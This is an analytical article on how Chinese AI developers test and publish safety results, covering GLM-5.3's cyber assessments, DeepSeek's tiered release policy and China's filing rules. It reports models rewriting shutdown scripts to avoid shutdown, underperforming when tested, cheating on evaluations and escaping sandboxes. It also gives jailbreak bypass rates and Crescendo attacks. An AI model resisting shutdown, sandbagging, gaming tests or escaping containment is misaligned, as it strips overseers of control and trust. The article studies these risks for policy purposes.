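CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. This fits Z.ai's own scores for building exploits, which put the model ahead of other open-weight models but behind the best closed ones. CAISI has no commercial reason to overrate a Chinese company's model, so its finding makes Z.ai's capability claims much easier to believe.

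Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, also reported tests of safeguards in their article of 29 September. In simulations, an attacker using simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with Anthropic's safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but accepted that defenders can benefit too.

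Even at the bottom of that range, the safeguards offer little protection, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 64% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in three attempts about 95% of the time. Such weak safeguards would only slightly delay a determined user, though they might put off a casual one.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai, and its chief executive had called for tighter chip controls on China less than three weeks earlier. The comparison with Claude also partly reflects how the two companies distribute their models. A downloaded model comes without the developer's filters and monitoring, so GLM-5.3 would probably have done worse than Claude even if Z.ai had trained it just as carefully to refuse.

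There are still good reasons to take the finding seriously. The weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware, including Z.ai, can run similar tests and dispute the result. CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits, and GLM-5.3 has the same base model. Z.ai could have fixed that weakness in its extra two weeks, but its model card includes no measurement showing that it did. The exact range of 64% to 100% may depend on Anthropic's choice of tests, but the broader conclusion that the safeguards were weak is more certain.

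Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on longer, multi-stage attacks, in which the model has to complete several steps in sequence, such as entering one computer and using what it finds there to reach another. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once. A scenario counts as completed even if the model failed most of its attempts, so the result doesn't show how reliably it can carry out these attacks. Its failure in the other ten is somewhat reassuring, but a human attacker could step in where the model gets stuck.

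*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the model also violated its instructions in separate evaluations. If a model reaches the right answer by breaking the rules of a test, its score may overstate the skill that the test was meant to measure. Z.ai had evidently considered this problem, since it explains in the model card that it restricted internet access to stop the model from cheating. Violating instructions also matters for safety, particularly in a model that people use as an agent with access to their files and accounts, but the card has no results on it.

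The dates show how late the outside evidence came. For Irregular, the table uses the date of Pogorelec's article.

| Published evidence | Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement | Days after the weights were due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's cyber benchmarks | 14 August | 0 | 14 days before |
| CAISI's assessment | 17 September | 34 | 20 |
| Anthropic's tests | 29 September | 46 | 32 |
| Irregular's tests | 30 October | 77 | 63 |

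A careful assessment takes weeks, and anyone testing the downloaded version of a model has to wait for the weights unless the developer gives them early access, so these delays don't show that the testers were slow. Z.ai worked with vetted security partners before it released the weights. If it had asked one of them to measure the safeguards and publish the results by 28 August, the findings could have influenced the decision to release. By the time Anthropic published its bypass rates, Z.ai could no longer take the weights back.

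## What each of the nine companies has published

Few other releases in the SemiAnalysis count came with cyber results comparable to those Z.ai published for GLM-5.3. About one in 49 releases from the four large internet companies has a safety result of any kind, compared with about one in 16 from the five start-ups.

| Company | Releases | With a result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 238 | 7 | 2.9% |
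| Tencent | 133 | 1 | 0.8% |
| ByteDance | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
| Baidu | 49 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Four large companies together | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |
| Five start-ups together | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| All nine | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

The reported breakdown combines DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, so there is no separate rate for any of them.

The start-ups account for 37% of the releases and 65% of the results. Part of the reason may be that DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun were all founded in 2023, so they have no models from 2021 and 2022, when safety results were probably even rarer. The large companies also release many specialised models, such as translation and speech systems, that few people would think to test for safety. A handful of documents could also account for the gap. If two start-up reports supplied five results each, the start-ups' rate would be 3.2% without them.

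The table is not a ranking, because releasing a model in many sizes, as Alibaba does with Qwen, can change a company's rate. One more Alibaba report with separate refusal rates for eight sizes that now have no result would bring its total to 15 results out of 238, or 6.3%, the same as the start-ups. If Alibaba had half as many releases and the same seven results, its rate would be 5.9%.

The order of the other three means even less. Baidu ranks ahead of ByteDance despite having half as many results, and one more result would put ByteDance ahead.

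### Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu

Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2, from July 2024, contains a typical behavioural test. The researchers collected prompts in four categories that tend to get past a model's safeguards, and measured how often the model gave a harmful answer. Qwen2-72B-Instruct did so for 2.4% of the prompts about fraud, compared with 3.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Both rates were much higher for prompts about pornography, at 22.9% for Qwen2-72B-Instruct and 23.6% for GPT-4.

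These findings meet the SemiAnalysis definition, but only for the chat version of the largest of Qwen2's five sizes.

In September 2025, Alibaba also released Qwen3Guard, a set of six models (three sizes, each in two variants) built solely to flag harmful prompts and replies. Alibaba published scores for how accurately they classify text. It is debatable whether such scores are safety results, because they measure how good the filter is, and a developer could attach an excellent filter to a model that readily gives harmful answers. If SemiAnalysis counted these scores, Qwen3Guard could account for six of Alibaba's seven results, leaving one for the rest of the Qwen range.

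ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu together have four results from 302 releases. There is no public list of the entries, so outsiders can't tell which documents the four results come from or what the companies tested. The two ByteDance results could come from a single report.

How much the missing results matter depends partly on how the companies distribute their models. ByteDance has mostly kept its Doubao models on its own servers, and Baidu did the same with Ernie until it released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. A hosted model is easier to correct, but the developer's own test results are harder for outsiders to replace. A researcher can download a Qwen model and test how it behaves without filters. With a closed Doubao model, the researcher can only send prompts through ByteDance's service and can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters.

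### Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun

Z.ai is reportedly the only one of the nine companies to have published a result every year since 2022. It therefore has at least five results, so the other four start-ups have at most 15 combined.

The kind of test has changed a lot over those years. In 2022, Z.ai (then known only as Zhipu) and Tsinghua University tested their GLM-130B model for social bias. The test, CrowS-Pairs, uses pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other, and measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped one. An unbiased model would score 50%. GLM-130B scored 65.8%, slightly better than GPT-3's 67.2%.

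In August 2025, Z.ai tested GLM-4.5 on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about topics such as illegal activities, privacy and mental health. The model got about 90% right overall but only 77% on unfairness and bias. A multiple-choice test mostly measures whether a model knows which answer is safe. A model can know this and still write malware when asked, so SafetyBench is weaker evidence than a test of refusals. A year later, Z.ai published cyber capability scores for GLM-5.3 but no refusal rate. Its record is the steadiest of the nine companies, but it has no consistent series of results that would show whether its models are getting safer.

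Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 includes a more demanding behavioural test. Moonshot used the open-source tool Promptfoo to generate attacks, and ran them against Kimi K2 and three models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Kimi K2 responded safely to about 98% of plain harmful requests, but only about 65% of the time to "Crescendo" attacks, which begin with innocent questions and move towards the harmful one over several turns.

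The bad number makes this result useful, because a business that read only the 98% would have thought the model very safe. Holistic AI's tests of a K2 model, using different prompts, pointed to the same weakness.

Much less is clear about MiniMax and StepFun, because the reported totals are compatible with either company having published several results or none. Holistic AI gave MiniMax's M2 a perfect score for jailbreak resistance, but that was an outside test and does not count among MiniMax's own published results.

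### DeepSeek's record before the policy

DeepSeek released its first large chat model, DeepSeek LLM 67B, in November 2023 and published a fairly thorough safety evaluation of it in a paper about five weeks later. Staff wrote 2,400 test questions in several categories of harm and checked the replies by hand. The model scored 97.8 on Do-Not-Answer, a public set of questions that a responsible model should decline, compared with 97.7 for ChatGPT and 96.5 for GPT-4.

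DeepSeek published less about safety as its models became more important. According to reports of the SemiAnalysis findings, it published a safety result when it launched V3 in December 2024, but not when it launched R1, which made the company famous, or V3.1 and the V4 family.

Even the credit for V3 may be generous. Its technical report includes a score on RewardBench, which shows a model two answers to the same question and checks whether it prefers the better one. In the safety part of the test, the better answer is often a refusal. V3 chose correctly 87% of the time. If SemiAnalysis accepted this result, it credited V3 for recognising safe answers rather than for giving them.

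The first R1 paper, in January 2025, mentioned safety only in passing. R1 did worse than V3 on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, mainly because it refused to answer some of the questions after safety training. DeepSeek wrote that R1 would have scored over 70% without that training. The company reported this drawback of safety training but not how often the model refused harmful requests.

Outside its research papers, DeepSeek has a general disclosure document, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. It lists model safety assessments and red-team testing among the company's measures against misuse, but gives no findings and doesn't link any test to a named model. The SemiAnalysis definition excludes this kind of assurance. In the same document, DeepSeek promises comprehensive technical reports for every model. The company clearly isn't reluctant to publish in general, which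 makes the small amount of safety material in those reports more noticeable.

### The safety report on R1

DeepSeek published a detailed evaluation of R1 on 17 September 2025, 240 days after releasing the model. The evaluation appeared in Nature with the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Nature's news service reported that the company had added information about safety in response to the reviewers' comments.

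An appendix to the longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the assessment in five parts:

- a description of the risk control system around DeepSeek's official service, which works separately from the model
- a comparison with other leading models on six public safety benchmarks
- tests on DeepSeek's own questions, sorted by type of harm
- an evaluation in several languages
- tests of resistance to jailbreaks

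DeepSeek tested R1 both with and without the risk control system, which is the most useful feature of the design. The results with the system apply to people who use DeepSeek's website, and those without it apply to people who download the weights. Other companies' models were tested with whatever filters their developers had added. Comparing them with unfiltered R1 therefore puts R1 at a disadvantage. A comparison with filtered R1 is fairer, but irrelevant to anyone running R1 on their own machines.

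Guo and colleagues rated R1's safety as moderate without the risk control system, comparable to that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with it. Most of R1's influence came through its weights, so the moderate rating matters more.

All five parts cover the model's behaviour or the controls around it. The assessment includes no test of dangerous capabilities, which is its largest gap given that R1's weights are public.

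The appendix clearly meets the SemiAnalysis definition, so R1 should be among the releases with a post-launch result. The 240-day delay is long but shorter than the survey's maximum of 349 days. It is unclear whether SemiAnalysis counted R1. If it missed the appendix, the corrected total would be 32 releases and the rate 3.7%.

In the same month, Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The report relied on unnamed sources and gave no details of the evaluation's scope or timing, so it could not count as a result for any model.

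Safety evidence for the V4 family also came late. DeepSeek upgraded V4 Pro on 13 August 2026, according to China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026), and commissioned an outside assessment of the new version. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out in late November, about 15 weeks after the upgrade and ten weeks after the SemiAnalysis count closed.

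### The policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing the risks of its models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) relayed a description of the policy as China's first frontier risk policy written specifically for open weights. The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. In the Beijing News article *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, 赵 (2026) gave examples such as a model that copies itself, seeks power or resists changes to its goals.

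In each area, DeepSeek's testers must determine, in order, what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The first step requires a dangerous-capability test and the second a behavioural one, so a developer that follows the policy can't rely on refusal rates alone. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of deception, distinguishing a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that does it readily.

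The third question has different answers for a hosted service and for a download, so the policy requires a separate approval for each. DeepSeek could offer a model on its website but withhold the weights. Open weights have been central to the company's identity, and it reaffirms its commitment to them in the policy, but it also accepts that some models may be too dangerous to release this way.

In each risk area, DeepSeek compares the candidate model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models that developers offer only as a service. It then assigns the candidate to one of three tiers, which determines how strict the conditions are.

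| Tier | Level in a given risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, risk mitigation, testing without guardrails, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

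A red line is a level of risk the company treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek takes some of its red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews. At L2, it must also consider releasing the model in stages, much as Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and must prefer safeguards that still work after release. For open-weight models, this rules out relying on server-side filters, so the safeguards must come mainly from training. DeepSeek says it will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

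Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.3 can illustrate the tiers. Suppose DeepSeek judged cyber risk only by ExploitBench, with GLM-5.3 (54.4%) as the strongest open-weight model and Anthropic's Fable 5 (78.0%) as the frontier. A new DeepSeek model would be L1 if it scored 50%, L2 if it scored 65%, and L3 if it scored 80%. In practice the boundaries will be less clear, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. A model can also be in different tiers for different risks, so one that leads the field in hacking would be L3 for cyber risk even if its chemistry results were mediocre.

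### Strengths and weaknesses of the tiers

The reasoning behind L1 is that a model adds little danger if people can already download something more capable. This is sensible for a single release, but the standard moves whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Now that Z.ai has released the weights of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek could treat a model with slightly weaker cyber skills as L1, even though Z.ai was worried enough about GLM-5.3's cyber skills to delay the download. If every developer used the same rule, the least cautious one would set the standard for all.

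DeepSeek seems to have recognized part of this problem. According to 程, DeepSeek's risk estimates must record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. That would let the company account for the combined risk of many similar models, but only if the estimate can override the tier, and it isn't clear that it can.

In its assessment, Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 less capable than both the best open-weight model and the best proprietary one in all five areas it tested. Under the new policy, the model would therefore probably have been L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could have released the weights without asking the ethics committee. But Concordia AI also found that the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them. It warned that the model often seemed to recognise this kind of test,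 so the exact figures should be treated with caution. They still show that a model well short of the frontier can behave in ways its developer would want to fix before releasing it.

Testing without guardrails would catch this sort of problem and may be the most valuable part of the policy. Press accounts differ on when DeepSeek requires the test. 程 lists it among the conditions for L2, while 刘 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) report that it applies to every model DeepSeek plans to release as open weights. The second version would be a much stronger requirement, since it would also cover L1 models such as V4 Pro 0813.

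DeepSeek will also be judging its own work. The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, and can invite outside experts. Its members come from the safety, legal and policy teams, but also from management and the teams that build models and products, who have the most to gain from a release. The policy separates the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases, which should help. 刘 doubted whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek does, because it keeps its record of the L3 safety margin internal and has not committed to publishing the full analysis.

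### What the policy could add to a later count

DeepSeek's policy does not add to the 31 results, because it contains no finding about any model and DeepSeek published it 11 weeks after the survey period ended. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the policy's tiers as applying to models that DeepSeek has developed but not yet released.

The policy could affect later counts, though. 程 reports that DeepSeek will publish a model card with every general-purpose model. The card must confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain the decision to release. Since the card comes out with the model, its results would be at-launch results.

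The summaries might meet the SemiAnalysis definition, depending on how DeepSeek writes them. The policy as reported would allow either specific findings or a general statement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

DeepSeek alone could change the figures noticeably by publishing specific findings. Ten new releases, each with a specific result in its card, would raise the total from 31 out of 857 to 41 out of 867, or 4.7%, and double the at-launch rate from 1.1% to 2.2%.

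The policy binds only DeepSeek, however. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published it, TechNode reported launches by two other companies in the survey. Alibaba had opened Qwen4-35B-A3B, which accepts multimodal input and up to a million tokens of text, and MiniMax had launched its new flagship, M4. Both models came too late for the SemiAnalysis count, so the figures in the table don't include any safety results for them.

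## What Chinese rules require developers to test and publish

Alibaba and MiniMax had no legal duty in China to publish safety results for the models they launched in early December 2026. Chinese law requires companies to test the services they open to the public and report the results to the government, but no rule in force requires them to publish those results. A company can therefore comply with the law without publishing any tests for SemiAnalysis to count.

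| Duty | Service open to the public in China | Weights offered only for download |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Required, mainly for harmful content | No clear requirement |
| Report the test to the state | Required before launch | No clear requirement |
| Publish the results | Not required | Not required |

The first two duties come mainly from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, brought them into force with six other agencies on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes almost any public chatbot.

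The transparency rules require much less. Providers must state publicly who their service is for and what it is suitable for. The national standard for these services adds their limitations and a summary of the underlying model. Such rules produce documents like DeepSeek's general disclosure, which lists safety measures but no findings.

### The security assessment and filing

The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but a company that wants the regulator to accept its filing has little choice about following it. The process has five steps:

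1. The company that will offer the service tests the training data, the model's answers and its own safety procedures, or hires an outside firm to do so.
2. It sends the cyberspace office of its province a filing form, the assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Officials there review the documents and put their own questions to the model.
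4. The provincial office passes the application to the CAC in Beijing for a final review.
5. The CAC gives the service a filing number, and the company can launch it.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model goes through a simpler registration with its local office.

The test questions must cover 31 risks in five categories. Eight concern political and other banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state, extremism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as stealing trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two concern whether answers are accurate and reliable enough for specialised uses such as medicine.

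A company needs at least 2,000 questions on these risks, plus 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and culture, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. Testers then draw samples and apply these pass marks:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
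| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers on the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The refusal test is stricter, but how informative it is depends on how the company words the questions. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K2 would have met a 95% pass mark on plain harmful requests but fallen far short on Crescendo attacks.

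Officials and any outside firm the company hired see these results. The public sees only a list of approved services, which had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. It gives each service's name, company, location and filing date, but no scores. A refusal rate for a named model is the kind of finding SemiAnalysis counted, but under these rules it goes into a government file.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacked routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on a state broadcaster's website. The filing process already includes refusal tests, but companies run them to get a service approved, and a model that passes may have new weaknesses a few months later. In the same report, Li Yangchun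 of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

### Weights that a developer only offers for download

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who provides a generative AI service to the Chinese public, including through a programming interface. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering such a service. A developer that only uploads weights to Hugging Face isn't clearly providing a service, because the answers come from whoever runs the model. The duty to file appears to fall on a company that downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot with them.

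All nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count run public services in China, so their main models usually go through the filing process anyway. The exemption matters more for the many smaller sizes and specialised versions that they publish only as downloads. It also means the process gives foreign users little protection. A business in Brazil that downloads a Qwen model gets the weights without the blocked keywords and other filters that Alibaba may have relied on to pass the assessment in China.

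Chinese standards envisage that outside bodies and security researchers will test and audit open models, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. But this doesn't oblige developers to wait for the findings before publishing a model's weights.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The government's fullest account of the risks of advanced models is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), by the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards. TC260 released the framework on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week. It worked on the text with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Geopolitechs'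 *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis of the previous version, described the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy.

The framework became more specific with each version. The 2024 version raised the possibility that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, The Straits Times reported. The 2026 version describes things that models have already done.

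Citing industry reports, TC260 wrote that some models had refused to shut down and had changed or disabled the shutdown script to continue a task. Others had recognised that they were being tested and had deliberately performed worse or hidden what they had done. Some had exploited flaws in a test environment to escape from it and break into real systems outside, in order to get a better score. The committee rightly concluded that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. It also makes a filing process less reliable if that process depends on a model's answers to prepared questions.

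The committee did not name the models, but Chinese ones have behaved similarly. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 rewrote shutdown scripts, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

The preface also raises recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems and progress speeds up. The committee wrote that AI already shows signs of this, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed what humans can foresee and control. In a section on cyberattacks, it warned that AI lets people with little skill carry out complex attacks, and that an AI agent pursuing a legitimate task may start an attack on its own.

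The committee acknowledged the familiar weaknesses of open weights, but it was just as critical of closed models, whose safeguards outsiders can hardly audit.

In a state television interview republished in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said the framework was not mandatory but gave regulators a yardstick for judging companies. He added that companies that follow it would earn more trust from users. Such pressure can work in China, where a company depends on the regulator's goodwill for its next filing. But the framework is less useful as a yardstick because, as Antipov noted, it has no binding thresholds for the most powerful models.

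The committee proposed to grade risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, and to match safeguards to the grade. A binding threshold would have to go further, for example by requiring any model that scores above 50% on ExploitBench to pass an outside review before its developer releases the weights. Under that rule, GLM-5.3 would have needed a review. DeepSeek's tiered policy comes closer to a binding threshold than the government's framework does.

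The framework could still lead to firmer rules, because the same committee writes the technical requirements for the filing process and could add test questions on the risks the framework describes. But the framework's opening principles make innovation and development the first priority, while on catastrophic risk it calls for studying possible common guidelines.

### State benchmarks and companies' promises

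On 13 July 2026, another government body, a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, invited companies and experts to help create a safety benchmark for generative AI (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The centre said existing frameworks could not meet the needs of safety governance. The benchmark will use automated stress tests and human reviewers to measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

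The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard. If these are the same 31 risks, it will mostly give companies a more uniform way to run tests they already have to pass. Better jailbreak tests would be valuable, but none of the six areas covers how a model could help someone plan a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

The state institute CAICT runs a separate voluntary scheme, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out. According to ChinAI, CAICT invited companies in 2026 to register models for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results.

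CAICT's earlier work also shows that a test can cover a serious risk without the results being made public. Its benchmark included questions on whether models seek power or show hostility to humanity, but an update in May 2025 reported only how often models made things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. All 15 models made things up more than 10% of the time.

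In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close ties to CAICT. They promised to test their models for safety through red-teaming and to be open about what the models can and cannot do. The second promise is much weaker than a promise to publish test results, because a company could keep it by describing a model's strengths and limits in general terms.

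The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more demanding. Zhipu signed them at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Neither company had published one by then, and the commitments include no penalty for missing the deadline.

### Complying without a dangerous-capability test

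SemiAnalysis claims that a Chinese lab can obey every rule without running a dangerous-capability test. This is true only if the binding rules apply to services rather than model development, the tests they require leave out dangerous capabilities, the documents that mention those capabilities are non-binding, and no other law requires such testing.

China's binding rules mostly don't regulate AI development, but its rules on ethics review in science are an exception. Since December 2023, they have required an extra review by outside experts for research on some kinds of AI, including models that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health. The reviewers could ask for a dangerous-capability test, but the rules don't require them to.

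The content of the required tests supports SemiAnalysis more clearly. The 31 risks include threats to national security and content that promotes terrorism, so a company may well ask its model how to make a bomb. That is a behavioural test, because the company passes if the model refuses, even if it knows the answer.

In the 2024 document that preceded the national standard, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people or replicate itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. But it attached no test or pass mark to this instruction, so a provider could comply without testing its models for these risks.

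Framework 3.0 is more detailed about these dangers but has no legal force, as Wen confirmed. The strongest objection to SemiAnalysis here is that a standard regulators use may work almost like a rule. If officials began asking for capability test results during the filing process, few companies would refuse. Outsiders might not notice this change for months, and it would still mainly affect models that companies offer as services.

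Other recent rules don't require tests for dangerous capabilities either. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but they don't specify any test for developers to run. In May, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents, according to The Straits Times. A developer that follows them will learn a good deal about how its agents misbehave, but it doesn't have to find out how much they could help an attacker. Antipov wrote in October that developers of frontier models still faced no mandatory check for dangerous capabilities.

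SemiAnalysis is therefore right about what the texts require, but its claim is narrower than it may sound because Chinese regulators can also act outside the filing process. Under the Interim Measures, they can inspect a service, demand explanations of its training data and algorithms, and order the provider to suspend it. A company that ignored an obvious danger would put its business at risk even if it had broken no specific testing rule.

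### What Chinese experts and officials say about binding duties

SemiAnalysis also reviewed 102 texts by Chinese experts and officials to gauge support for stricter rules. Frontier or loss-of-control risks appeared in 86% of the texts by technical scientists, but in only 22% of those by legal scholars and 23% of those by serving officials. Only 13 of the 102 called for binding duties on frontier developers.

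The gap between the groups is large, and it matters because the people who would draft and enforce a law seem to write least about these risks. The exact percentages should carry less weight. If the sample included only a few officials, 23% could mean three texts out of 13, and one more article would change it noticeably. The percentages also depend on the choice of texts, since an official writing about chatbots for children has no reason to bring up self-replicating AI.

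Individual officials' writings may also be a poor guide to what the government thinks. Framework 3.0, published under the CAC's guidance, discusses loss of control at length, and President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. The figure of 13 texts is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that even scientists who worry about these risks rarely ask for a law. But many of the other 89 texts may not have discussed legal duties at all, which isn't the same as opposing them.

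Some in China reject the American warnings altogether. The Straits Times reported that the Global Times, a state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic. Amodei's plan includes chip controls, so a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that it would protect America's lead as well as the world. The same grievance appears in TC260's Framework 3.0, which lists export controls and technological monopolies among the risks to AI safety because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

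This justifies distrusting the terms of Amodei's proposal, but not dismissing the risks. That same week, China's own standards committee described models that deceive testers and escape from isolation. Some Chinese officials accept that the danger is real but attribute it to American products. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote on 13 September that models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. By the same logic, a Chinese model with similar capabilities should worry him too, especially if anyone can download it.

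Wen takes a more moderate position. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) carried a longer version of the television interview, in which he argued for a "dynamic balance" where safety requirements rise and fall with the risk. He didn't think this would hold back innovation, since unsafe innovation can do more harm than good. The principle would justify strict duties for the few most capable models and almost none for the rest, but someone would first have to measure how capable each model is.

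A general AI law could impose that duty. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan. In August 2026, foreign ministry official Sun Xiaobo told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that Beijing was also weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs, and presented these as part of the contest with Washington. Controls with that purpose could stop a company from releasing its best weights abroad and still not require safety tests.

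## What missing results do and do not say about testing

Chinese law lets companies keep their safety results private, so when a release has no published result, either the company never tested it or it kept the findings to itself. Many readers of the 3.6% figure will assume that the company never tested. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. SemiAnalysis found no published safety result for a release.
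2. If the company had tested the release, it would have published a result.
3. Therefore the company did not test it.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is probably true, although SemiAnalysis may have missed a few reports. The conclusion depends mainly on the second, which is a claim about how companies behave, and the count contains no evidence for it.

### What follows from silence

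An example with invented numbers shows how much the second premise matters. Suppose 100 labs each release a model, and 50 of them first tested their models for dangerous capabilities. Before we look for a given lab's report, we should assign a 50% chance that the lab ran a test.

Suppose 50 of 100 labs ran a safety test. If only one in ten of those 50 publishes its results, 95 labs publish nothing. Of those 95, 45 ran a test, so the chance that a lab with no published results ran one is about 47%. If eight in ten publish, 60 labs publish nothing and only ten of them ran a test, so the chance falls to about 17%.

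| Share of testers that publish | Silent labs that tested | Silent labs that did not | Chance that a silent lab tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 5 in 10 | 25 | 50 | 33% |
| 8 in 10 | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| All | 0 | 50 | 0% |

Let p be the estimated chance that a lab tested, before checking whether it published results, and let q be the chance that a lab publishes if it tested. If the lab published nothing, the chance that it tested is p(1 − q) / (1 − pq), which is close to p when q is small. If one in ten labs that test publish their results, someone who started at 10% would end at 9%, and someone who started at 90% would end at 89%. Two people who disagreed about Chinese labs before the SemiAnalysis report could reasonably disagree almost as much after it.

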